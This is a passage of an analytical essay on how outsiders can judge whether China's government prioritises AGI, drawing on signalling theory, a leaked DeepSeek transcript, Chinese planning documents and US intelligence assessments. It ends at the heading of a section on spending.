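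States can also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan might have won concessions by explaining why it thought its chances were that good, but Russia would have had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

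A government that badly wants AGI may understate its interest while it still depends on foreign chips. One that has little interest in AGI may exaggerate it to attract researchers or to get a better deal in negotiations. So an analyst who knows only that a government has reasons to mislead can't correct for them by assuming the opposite of what it says.

### What makes a signal believable

A costly signal is an act whose burden would deter a state with different intentions from copying it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by accepting a loss up front, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer a loss later if they break their word, usually because the public at home would punish them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the second idea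 to Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way to make American threats of war believable.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff and that the model doesn't explain why. Slantchev later argued that military moves tie hands and sink costs at the same time. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds costs that a sender pays in instalments and costs that a sender can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, high costs of any of the four kinds made signals more credible, but low costs could do so only if they were reducible.

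Public promises bind China's leaders only weakly. Fearon noted that binding a leader this way assumes the leader answers to somebody. A perfectly secure leadership would have to stake its international reputation, spend money or take military risks instead. Xi Jinping is not perfectly secure, but no electorate can remove him for breaking a promise about AI. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) casts doubt on whether public commitments bind leaders much even in democracies, because voters care about their country's reputation whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat.

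Georgetown CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* applies these ideas to AI and recommends pledges that a government could not back out of without losing money, reputation or political support. But a rival learns something from such a pledge only if an insincere government would lose more by breaking it than it gained.

### An example with numbers

Economists study this problem as a signalling game, in which one player knows its own type and the other tries to infer it from the first player's actions. *Signaling Games* (2007) traces the earliest work to Michael Spence's model of education, in which a degree can reveal ability because less able people find it harder to earn.

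Suppose Washington will lift its chip export controls only if it believes AGI is not a Chinese priority. Lifting them is worth $30 billion to China, whatever its aims. (All figures in this example are invented.) Beijing could try to convince Washington in three ways.

| Act | Cost if AGI is not a priority | Cost if AGI is a priority | Which China would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to race | 0 | 0 | Either |
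| Accept inspectors and a cap on training runs | $10 billion | $80 billion | Only one without the priority |
| Scrap half its AI chips | $60 billion | $150 billion | Neither |

An act separates two types of state only if its cost is more than the gain for one type and less than the gain for the other. The promise is cheap talk, because China could make it at no cost whether or not it was true. Scrapping the chips costs far more, but neither type of China would do it, so Washington learns nothing from Beijing's refusal. Only the inspections separate the two types. A China without the priority would come out $20 billion ahead by accepting them, while a China with the priority would lose $50 billion, so only the first would accept.

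The example assumed that export relief was worth the same to China whether or not it wanted AGI, but a China that wanted AGI would probably value the chips more. If they were worth $90 billion to it, it would also accept the cap, which would cost it $80 billion, and Washington would no longer learn anything from the inspections. The same would happen if it could cheat on the cap cheaply enough.

Analysts won't know exactly how much China would lose by accepting inspections, so they have to work with probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks China would accept inspections 70% of the time if AGI were not a priority, and 5% of the time if it were. The likelihood ratio is 14, so acceptance would lower the probability that AGI is a priority from 50% to about 7%. Refusal would raise it only to 76%, because China might have other reasons to keep foreign inspectors out even if AGI were not a priority.

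### When cheap talk still informs

Fearon's result depends on the speaker wanting the listener to believe the same thing whatever the truth is. When the two sides share an interest, talk can be informative even if the speaker risks and gives up nothing by talking. Fearon cites work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showing that such statements can credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously. States that deal with each other repeatedly in similar situations may also protect a reputation for honesty.

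One speech can contain both informative and uninformative statements. If Beijing and Washington both fear an accident with AI, a Chinese official has little reason to lie about which accidents worry Beijing most. But he or she also has an obvious reason to lie about whether China would honour a limit on training.

Some statements also have consequences that an insincere speaker would want to avoid. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) discusses noncommittal German statements to Russia that nobody could have thought put Germany's reputation at stake. A government that declines to promise support still risks driving the listener toward other allies, so the listener has reason to take the refusal seriously. Similarly, a Chinese leader who announced a race to AGI would invite tighter export controls, so the announcement should count for more than a denial, unless it was mainly meant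 to rally people at home.

### Can great powers know each other's intentions at all?

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that great powers can hardly ever be confident about one another. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends this view against scholars who think intentions can be inferred, and a policy brief of 2015 applies it to the United States and China. By intentions Rosato means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. The argument has five premises:

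1. Such plans are private. Even in a democracy only a handful of people know them, and those people can lie.
2. A state's domestic character does not reveal them.
3. Its behaviour does not reveal them either.
4. States have reasons to conceal or misrepresent their plans.
5. Plans can change.

Rosato concludes that great powers will treat one another's growing strength as a threat, and that the United States and China will compete intensely if China keeps rising.

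Rosato questions whether a state's domestic character reveals its intentions, observing that historians with full archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Even knowing a state's goal would not reveal how it intends to pursue it, since a state that wants only security may seek it by destroying a rival. Similarly, China's leaders plainly want technological self-reliance, but that doesn't show whether they think they need AGI to get it.

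Rosato argues that great powers seldom disarm enough to prove their intentions, and that delegates to the 1932 disarmament conference could not separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI chips are even harder to sort, because a company can use the same cluster to improve a shopping app or to train a frontier model. Past conduct is a guide to present intentions only if the leader, the leader's goals and the circumstances have all stayed the same.

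Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in *International Security*, in an exchange titled *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Three of them had given reasons to disagree in earlier work, which Keren Yarhi-Milo summarises. Glaser and Kydd hold that changes in a state's armaments can be evidence of its intentions. Glaser argues that a build-up can persuade an adversary that a state is more dangerous than it seemed, and that arms control can reassure where offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable. Haas found that, at the end of the Cold War, most American leaders came to believe that Mikhail Gorbachev was a liberal only after he proposed major democratic reforms. On this view, large enough domestic changes can reveal intentions.

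Rosato replied in the same exchange and later in a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, which examines pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. Rosato argues that in every case they mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. Haas and Rosato disagree about the same events, and part of the disagreement is about how much confidence counts as trust, since a president can believe that a rival has changed while the armed forces keep preparing for war.

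Rosato makes a good case that outsiders cannot be certain of a state's intentions, but a weaker one that they cannot make useful estimates. Even if each kind of evidence can mislead, all of them together may still change the odds. Rosato's subject is also harder in one respect than the question of AGI. A government can decide to use force within days, but a crash AGI programme would take years of building and hiring, which gives outsiders more chances to notice it.

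The premise about change is the hardest to answer. Even a complete record of what China's leaders think now might not show whether they would later join a slowdown. Knowing their intentions would not guarantee an agreement either, because states that know exactly what each other wants may still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain later. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes it as the more serious danger as states approach superintelligence.

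### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Rosato asks what governments could know about a rival's intentions. Yarhi-Milo studied how governments actually judge those intentions, in a 2013 article and the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She examined British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the views of the Soviet Union held by the Carter and second Reagan administrations. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and on interviews with former officials.

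Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. They might rely on military capabilities, or on costly actions such as invasions and treaties. The third explanation, which she calls selective attention, is that leaders and agencies might each pick out different evidence. For each case, she checked whether assessments changed when each explanation predicted they would, and then whether the documents gave the predicted reason.

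Selective attention fitted the evidence best. Leaders relied on their prior beliefs and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies relied mainly on counts of weapons. Both approaches led to serious errors about Germany in 1938. In September, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". In April, the British chiefs of staff had judged from the size of the German army that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

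Expensive and risky actions did not settle arguments about intentions either. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter decided that Moscow was bent on expansion. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had thought so for months. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration and did not change his mind. Carter seems to have reacted partly because he felt personally betrayed. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and come away believing that they understood each other.

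By mid-1988 Ronald Reagan had concluded that Soviet aims had changed, partly because of the planned withdrawal from Afghanistan and partly because he liked Gorbachev. American intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defence secretary, never revised his.

All the observers in the study were Western democracies, because other states' archives are not open enough. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the chiefs of staff may have counted weapons because that was their job. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whose assessments were correct, so the book doesn't show that either kind of evidence is better.

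Yarhi-Milo's research suggests why specialists on Chinese AI might keep disagreeing. People who have met Chinese founders and people who track chip shipments are each likely to trust the evidence they know best. Yarhi-Milo also found that intelligence analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then inferred intentions from those estimates. Someone analyzing Chinese AI could make the same mistake by assuming that China is racing and must therefore have hidden chips, adding those chips to the estimated total, and then citing the total as evidence of a race.

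Even a signal that perfectly separates the two types in theory may therefore fail to persuade. If Beijing accepted inspections, an official who thought like Weinberger could dismiss its acceptance as a trick.

### The leaked remarks of DeepSeek's founder

DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time in May 2026. On 22 May, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* reported that Liang Wenfeng had told investors that open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation. A purported transcript of the four-hour meeting later circulated on the Chinese internet as a PDF, and The Low Down, an Asian technology publication, printed extracts. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said that Yicai, a state-owned news outlet, had also reported on a transcript.

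The transcript is probably genuine in substance, since its main point matches what TMTPOST had reported in May, but a forger could have worked from that report. In late July, Bloomberg's reporters still described the comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang.

A leak looks like an index because the speaker did not mean outsiders to hear it. Liang had no obvious reason to mislead Washington in a closed meeting, but he did have reason to impress the people in the room. TMTPOST expected the investors to include Alibaba, Tencent and the Big Fund, a state-backed chip fund. A founder who wanted long-term investment from them might talk about AGI even if he mostly planned to sell chatbots.

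Telling investors that profit will come second could have put some of them off, though. That would make it a costly signal, but it may have deterred few of them, because investors took up the whole round of 50 billion yuan. Liang himself provided 20 billion yuan, or 40% of the round, so he bears a large share of the loss if research crowds out profit. But he might also have invested that much to keep control or because he thought the shares were cheap.

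The best support for the remarks comes from what Liang and his companies did earlier. In April 2023 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and it set up DeepSeek a month later (Fortune, 2025). In early 2025, when DeepSeek could have profited from its sudden fame, it kept putting research ahead of quick earnings, according to The Star. Liang had also spoken of such ambitions in interviews well before the 2026 fundraising, but grand aims also helped him recruit. In one interview, quoted in a Reuters profile republished by Fidelity, he said that the world's hardest problems attract the best talent.

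Because of this record, the leak should change an analyst's view of DeepSeek only slightly. Suppose the analyst already thought it 80% likely that Liang ranks AGI above profit. The chance that he would say so to investors is perhaps 90% if it is true and perhaps 45% if it is not. The statement is therefore twice as likely if it is true, which raises the analyst's probability to 89%.

The leak should change the analyst's view of the Chinese government even less. Thompson mentions it while explaining why experts are now less sure that China's government and labs are not devoted to AGI, but it is evidence about only one lab. The Big Fund's interest adds little, because that state fund exists to build up China's chip industry. Liang discussed Huawei's chips at the meeting, and the fund may only have wanted DeepSeek to buy Chinese hardware.

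Leaks also reach outsiders selectively. Liang talked about pricing, company organisation and the shortage of compute, but his remarks about AGI spread most widely. If he had spent all four hours on pricing, few Americans would have heard about the meeting. Anyone who collects leaks about Chinese AI will therefore tend to find more ambition in them than in a random sample of private meetings.

*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported on 25 July that the company had suspended a second funding round, days after the comments attributed to Liang spread online. The timing is slight evidence that DeepSeek did not plant the leak to attract money. If the round resumes, Liang will know that officials in Beijing and Washington may read whatever he tells investors, so a second transcript would be weaker evidence of his intentions than the first.

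## Official statements, old and new

Because leaks are rare, most of what outsiders know about Beijing's aims for AI comes from documents that the Party and the government chose to publish, mainly for domestic readers. The State Council uses its plans to direct the work of ministries, provinces and state-owned firms, so if it states a goal insincerely, officials may spend years pursuing it. This makes the plans somewhat more credible than statements that have no consequences for the speaker. They are still hard to interpret, because their drafters use stock phrases and rarely rank their goals.

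### How specialists read a Chinese official text

Specialists look first at who issued a text. Decisions of the Party's central bodies outrank those of the State Council, which outrank those of a ministry or a city. A signed article carries only its author's authority, even when the author is powerful. The essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026 is therefore better evidence of his ministry's views than of the Politburo's decisions.

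The same body can also issue different kinds of text. The Politburo settles policy at its ordinary meetings, but at a "collective study session" its members listen to an expert and then to a speech by Xi. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, asked several specialists about the April 2025 session. One of them, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, describes these sessions in DigiChina's *Forum* as chances for experts to brief the leaders and for Xi to signal his views to an industry.

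A statement's audience matters as much as the speaker's rank. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven men on the Politburo's Standing Committee, outranks any minister. But he was speaking to foreigners at Davos in January 2025 when he made the remark the Skeptic quoted in ChinaTalk's debate, that China would not join in unrestrained international competition, and it didn't require any Chinese official to act differently. Officials do have to carry out the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which calls for China to win "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", as Martin Chorzempa points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). The two texts don't quite contradict each other, since a government can compete hard and still accept some restraints, but Ding's remark doesn't help much in guessing which restraints China would accept.

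The wording of official statements also matters, especially the verbs. Triolo reports that in the Five-Year Plan, planners demand "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" but ask officials only to "explore" building ultra-large computing clusters. A box in the State Council's 2017 AI plan lists eight topics in basic theory. In the English translation, seven begin with "research", and the eighth, on quantum computing and cognition, begins with "explore". Planners seem to use "explore" for things that are far off or may not work.

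Because officials copy phrases from one document to the next, analysts can usually learn more from a new phrase than from a repeated one. Party newspapers then explain the new phrase to officials who were not involved in choosing it, and these explanations can narrow its meaning.

The last step is to look for implementing documents. The industry ministry followed the 2017 plan within months with a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as more immediate guidance with some concrete metrics. Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* says central documents often serve as signals that clear the way for later policymaking and investment. If a phrase leads to no such documents after a year or two, it was probably a weak instruction at most.

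### One Chinese term, several English ones

In 通用人工智能, 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose", and 人工智能 is the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide lists three translations in use: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

Translators at CSET, the Georgetown centre, used "general purpose AI" in their version of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with the scientist who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. They explain in a note that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, not one that resembles human cognition. This description fits Zhu badly, though it may well be right about Chinese writers in general. He told the interviewer that general AI must be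 able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and make decisions driven by its own values, which is more than many American definitions of AGI require. He also promoted a test of general AI inspired by developmental tests for infants.

A CSET study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, by contrast, treats "broadly capable" AI and AGI as the same thing, and says China announced in 2017 that it intended to build it. The study and the translators therefore agree about what the Chinese term usually means but disagree about what AGI means. If AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, it doesn't have to think as people do, so the translators' reason for avoiding the word is much weaker. But "broadly capable" could also describe a system that falls well short of matching people.

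An analyst has to work out the term's meaning from the surrounding text, because a dictionary won't settle it. Zhu describes the machine he has in mind, whereas a planning document normally just includes the term in a list.

### What the 2017 plan committed China to

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It has three steps, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

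- By 2020, Chinese AI was to be in step with advanced levels elsewhere, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan.
- By 2025, China was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan.
- By 2030, China's theories, technologies and applications should reach world-leading levels, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

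Transformer summarises the last goal as China becoming a world leader, which is milder than DigiChina's translation. The Chinese adjective, 主要, can mean either "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major AI innovation centre of the world" is also a possible translation. China could become a major centre without displacing any other country, whereas only one country can be the primary centre. The stronger reading fits the plan as a whole better, since the plan also refers to building a first-mover advantage and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology".

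The plan uses 通用人工智能 only once, at the end of a long item on big data in its box of research topics. The Jamestown Foundation translates the phrase containing it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and takes it as proof that general intelligence was a core research target from the start. DigiChina's translators, working within days of the plan's release, wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Their reading, in which "common" describes models that serve many purposes, fits the surrounding text better, since the same box lists "common swarm intelligence computing paradigms" a few lines later. Qian also thinks analysts could safely take the term in 2017 to mean general-purpose AI.

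Other passages in the 2017 plan support the Jamestown view more than the disputed phrase does. They call for AI with strong powers of generalisation, for brain-inspired computing, and for systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The last goal concerns combinations of people and machines, but it still goes beyond better factory software. The CSET study found that most Chinese AI papers in its sample dealt with routine applications, but it also found a significant body of work on what it calls precursors to AGI. A research agenda as broad as the plan's would produce about that mixture whether or not anyone in the State Council had AGI in mind.

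*AI Policy and China* reports that DigiChina's four translators of the plan split up to offer three views of its significance. One view was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", while another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. If the second view is right, some of the grand language was there to win money and attention for the ministries and scientists who drafted the plan.

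The plan is therefore strong evidence that the state was competing for leadership in AI, but almost no evidence that it prioritized AGI. Anyone listing every promising line of AI research in 2017 would probably have included an item on general models.

### From the Politburo meeting of 2023 to "AI+"

In late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the readout of a Politburo meeting said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, create an environment for innovation, and pay attention to preventing risks. Heide notes that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted the idea. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* adds that the term had apparently never appeared before in a statement attributed to Xi.

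The sentence comes straight after one about electric cars and charging stations, which suggests that the drafters had a promising industry in mind. Party media explained the term in more than one way. The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) takes its headline, which is about industry, from an article that the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran that June. But the state-run Economic Daily, quoted by Heide, defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which seems to describe more than a general-purpose product.

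Within weeks, the Beijing city government had issued two implementing documents, one of which called the need for compute "urgent". The city planned a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, with priority access for teams in the city that were training large models. It also planned a data partnership with nine initial members, and wanted more research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Heide sees these plans as a clear shift toward the methods of DeepMind and OpenAI. That description is fair, and the documents are good evidence of an effort to catch up with the frontier. But most of the measures concern large models, and a city that only wanted its companies to compete with ChatGPT would have adopted nearly all of them.

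Enthusiasm then cooled, at least in public. AEI quotes ChinaTalk's account of the 2024 session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Some delegates had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" the year before, but by 2024 most of them considered AGI a distant goal with little connection to China's economic problems.

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) urges China to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". AEI took the session as proof that Beijing cares more about adoption than about AGI, quoting passages on industry, education and international cooperation. Jamestown instead quoted Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and saw a tacit endorsement of AGI.

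The Chinese readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, partly supports each account. The phrase Jamestown quotes opens a sentence saying that, to get ahead in AI, China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. AEI left out that sentence, whose emphasis on research counts against the idea that Xi cared only about adoption. Jamestown's "decisive" is not in the Chinese, since 先机 means an early opportunity. The readout does not use 通用人工智能. It tells officials to concentrate their forces on advanced chips and basic software, which sounds like a crash programme, but a country would need these whether it was planning a rush to AGI or trying to escape American export controls.

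In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI+" plan, which promises "a revolutionary leap in productivity and profound changes in production relations", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*. In Marx's theory, new productive forces eventually overturn the relations between classes and begin a new stage of history, so a Party theorist who used these terms was comparing AI to something like the steam engine. Jamestown treats this language, together with the plan's support for AI agents and scientific models, as a commitment to applied AGI. But people who think of AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology also favour the steam engine comparison. The wording shows that the State Council expects AI to change a great deal, but not whether it expects machines that match people.

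### "Explore": the Five-Year Plan and after

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, encourages innovation in multimodal AI, AI agents, robots and swarm intelligence. In Qian's version, it then tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence promotes both general-purpose large models and models for particular industries.

Johanna Costigan, an independent writer who contributed to DigiChina's discussion of the plan, translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and says the phrase is the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. The separate listing that Qian pointed out is evidence against her translation. General-purpose models already exist, and Chinese companies sell them, so it would be odd for planners to call for exploring paths toward them. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to something nobody has built yet.

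Costigan's other point does not depend on the disputed translation. The premier's annual work report, released the same month, did not mention AGI. She infers that planners consider AGI worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. That fits the verb "explore" and is hard to reconcile with AGI being a priority, since officials generally put urgent matters in both documents.

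Chorzempa counts six mentions of AI in the previous plan, which makes the rise to 52 nearly ninefold. VandeHei reports a fivefold rise, presumably because the two counted differently. Both figures show that AI matters much more to Chinese planners than it did in 2021, but they aren't evidence about their plans for AGI.

*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the LessWrong forum, noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and concluded that the drafters probably don't understand what it would mean. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the goals in five-year plans usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so the phrase would commit resources in a way the 2017 plan did not. The commenter also expected more concrete policy documents within months. An analyst can check that prediction by looking for ministry and provincial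 documents that repeat the phrase and attach targets to it. Documents that repeat it without targets would support the original post.

Qian sees the influence of AGI-minded scientists in the plan's list of technologies, and cites a 2025 speech in which the computer scientist Ya-Qin Zhang connected swarms of agents with collective intelligence. The influence may be real, but the listing of swarm intelligence is weak evidence for it, because swarm intelligence was already one of the main headings of the 2017 plan and planners may have carried it over.

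Over the whole period the term has come and gone:

| Text | Issuer | 通用人工智能 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | State Council | Once, in a list of research topics | Research on models and theory |
| Study session, October 2018 | Politburo | No | Breakthroughs in AI's "uncharted zones" |
| Meeting, April 2023 | Politburo | Yes | "Attach importance" to it |
| Study session, April 2025 | Politburo | No | Self-reliance, applications, basic research |
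| "AI+" plan, August 2025 | State Council | No | AI throughout the economy |
| Work report, March 2026 | Premier | No | Adoption and open-source models |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | Yes | "Explore" paths to it |

Read alone, the entries marked "yes" would suggest that the state has been pursuing AGI since ChatGPT appeared, but the other entries give no sign that it is even aware of AGI. If AGI were the leadership's first priority, the term would probably appear more regularly, or not at all if the leadership wanted to keep the goal secret.

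Rank matters too in reading the article on an "intelligence explosion" that Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published in November 2026. Qiushi prints Xi's speeches, which officials have to study, but also essays by scholars and lesser officials, which they can ignore. Still, the article's warning about human survival is a striking change from earlier statements. The 2017 plan listed the dangers of AI as lost jobs, violations of privacy, legal problems and trouble in international relations, and the Politburo's sentence of 2023 mentioned only "risk prevention". Qiushi's editors would hardly have run the article if the leadership considered such ideas foolish, so it is modest evidence that very powerful AI has become a respectable topic near the top of the Party.

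### How much an old plan should count

People who say that China is racing often cite the 2017 plan, which was nine years old in 2026. The plan is still worth taking seriously because its final target isn't due until 2030 and the State Council has not withdrawn it. Plans like this also create institutions, budgets and careers, and the people who depend on them have a strong incentive to preserve the goals. Planners' vocabulary can also last for years, as the reappearance of the term "swarm intelligence" in 2026 shows.

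The case against relying on the plan is that it predates ChatGPT, the American chip controls of 2022 and DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025. Its drafters were not thinking about the kind of AI that people now argue about. They mentioned natural language understanding, but they put natural language processing last of eight key technologies, and the first research topic they listed for it was "short text computing".

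A simple model illustrates how quickly an old aim loses its value as evidence. If leaders revise the aim with probability *h* each year, it has a probability of 1 − *h* of lasting one year. If the years are independent, its probability of lasting nine years is (1 − *h*)^9.

| Yearly chance of revision (*h*) | Unrevised after 1 year | After 3 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 63% |
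| 10% | 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 13% |

At a 10% yearly chance of revision, an aim from 2017 is more likely than not to have changed by 2026. Nobody knows the true value of *h*, and that uncertainty slightly raises the estimated chance that the aim is unchanged. An analyst who thought the three values equally likely should average the three results, which gives a 38% chance. Averaging the values of *h* first and then applying the formula would give only 33%. The first figure is higher because the cases in which aims are very durable pull the average up.

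The model is seriously limited because it assumes the same chance of revision every year, whereas governments tend to change course after a shock. Suppose the chance was 5% in each of seven ordinary years and 40% in each of two unusual ones, the year after ChatGPT's release and the year of DeepSeek's breakthrough. The chance that the aim went unrevised for all nine years then falls to about 25%.

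The formula also assumes that the aim existed in the first place, which is safe for the 2030 leadership goal but not for AGI. If an analyst gives even odds that the disputed phrase in the 2017 plan expressed a real aim to build AGI, and sets *h* at 10%, the chance that such an aim existed and has lasted unchanged is half of 39%, or about 19%. A revised aim has not necessarily been abandoned, either. Leaders who had no interest in AGI in 2017 could have developed one after ChatGPT, and leaders with a vague interest could have become determined. The model shows only how far to discount the old text, so an analyst has to read newer texts to find the direction of any change.

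An aim's age counts from the last time leaders stated it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 expressed interest in exploring AGI. That statement was nine months old in December, so at the same 10% rate there was about a 92% chance that the aim still held. This is the main reason to prefer the Five-Year Plan to the 2017 plan as evidence, even though its wording is mild. The 2017 plan also may not have been about AGI at all.

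### A slogan that disappeared

"Made in China 2025" is a good test of the model because official statements came to differ from the policy. The State Council launched it in 2015 as a ten-year programme to upgrade Chinese manufacturing in ten sectors, including chips, robots, aircraft and electric vehicles. One goal was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. The industry ministry's first action plan for AI was meant to implement both this programme and the 2017 AI plan.

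The slogan alarmed the United States, and American officials cited it to justify tariffs in 2018. Chinese state media used it much less from the middle of that year, and the premier, Li Keqiang, left it out of his annual work report in March 2019. An analyst who judged China's aims by its official vocabulary would have concluded that those aims had changed greatly after four years.

But the policies continued under other names. In DigiChina's discussion of the 2026 plan, Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, calls integrated circuits and large aircraft "perennial priorities." Another contributor, Charles Sun of Yale, reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government agencies compare bids. Officials would have no use for such a rule if they had given up on replacing foreign suppliers.

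In any given year, then, a phrase can be much more likely to disappear than leaders are to change the aim behind it, especially once foreigners have begun to quote the phrase. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose officials would have dropped the slogan 90% of the time if they had abandoned the policy, and 60% of the time if they had kept the policy but wanted less attention from Washington. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an analyst who had put the chance of abandonment at 20% should have raised it only to 27% after the slogan disappeared.

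The same reasoning applies to the "AI+" plan's omission of AGI. By August 2025 Chinese officials knew that Americans were scanning their documents for signs of a race, and that such signs could lead to tighter chip controls. The omission is therefore only slight evidence that China isn't prioritising AGI, and weaker evidence than Transformer's reporter seems to think.

Analysts could tell that the policy continued after 2019 because lower-level documents kept naming the same sectors and favouring the same domestic suppliers. Ministries and provinces need written instructions to carry out a policy. A further test is whether spending matched the documents.

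### Where American intelligence agencies got "2030"

The most authoritative American statements about China's aims in AI come from the annual threat assessment, in which the intelligence agencies summarise their views for Congress. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China had a "multifaceted" national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential country in AI by 2030 (Defense One, 2026). In 2026 they wrote, as Gabbard told Congress, that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030.

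The newer sentence claims slightly more than the older one, with no more visible evidence. It describes what leaders intend, whereas the older one describes a strategy, which readers can compare with published documents. Neither sentence is about AGI, and the 2026 assessment's passage on AI, which goes on to describe how widely China is adopting the technology, never uses the term. Both sentences describe competition for leadership in AI, and people who cite them as official confirmation of a race to AGI are reading AGI into them.

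The agencies gave no public source for the date, but the 2017 plan is the obvious candidate. Parts of the US government had already read the plan as a bid for leadership. In its 2020 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon cited it by name for the ambition to lead the world by 2030. The word "displace" could also come from the plan, if someone started from the translation "the world's primary AI innovation center".

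This explanation does not fully account for the timing. In its section on Chinese technology, the U.S. *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* lists AI as one of five priorities, along with fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors, but gives no target date for leadership in it. The plan was already almost seven years old. If the agencies were only repeating a public document, it is a little strange that they waited so long to include its date in that section. They may have learned something new in the following year. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Congress more interested in Chinese AI, and the drafters looked for something to say about it.

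Outsiders can't tell from the date which explanation is right, because the agencies would also have written "2030" if a secret source had confirmed the plan's goal. A detail that appears nowhere in Chinese publications would have been stronger evidence of a secret source, but neither assessment contains one. The date most likely rests on the 2017 plan, perhaps with secret confirmation that outsiders can't assess.

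Counting the same evidence more than once can make an analyst overconfident. If an analyst starts at even odds and gives the 2017 plan a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for some claim about China's present aims, the probability of that claim rises to 60%. Counting the 2025 and 2026 assessments as two more pieces of evidence of the same strength raises the odds to almost 3.4 to 1, or 77%. But if both assessments derive from the plan, the probability should still be 60%, before any discount for the plan's age.

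## Spending, chips and research as evidence

Money spent on a data centre can't be spent on anything else, so spending tends to reveal more about a state's priorities than its plans do. But spending is evidence of interest in AGI only if a state with other aims would have spent differently. For each kind of conduct, an analyst therefore has to ask how differently China would behave if it were racing to AGI than if it were not.

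### How much the two countries spend

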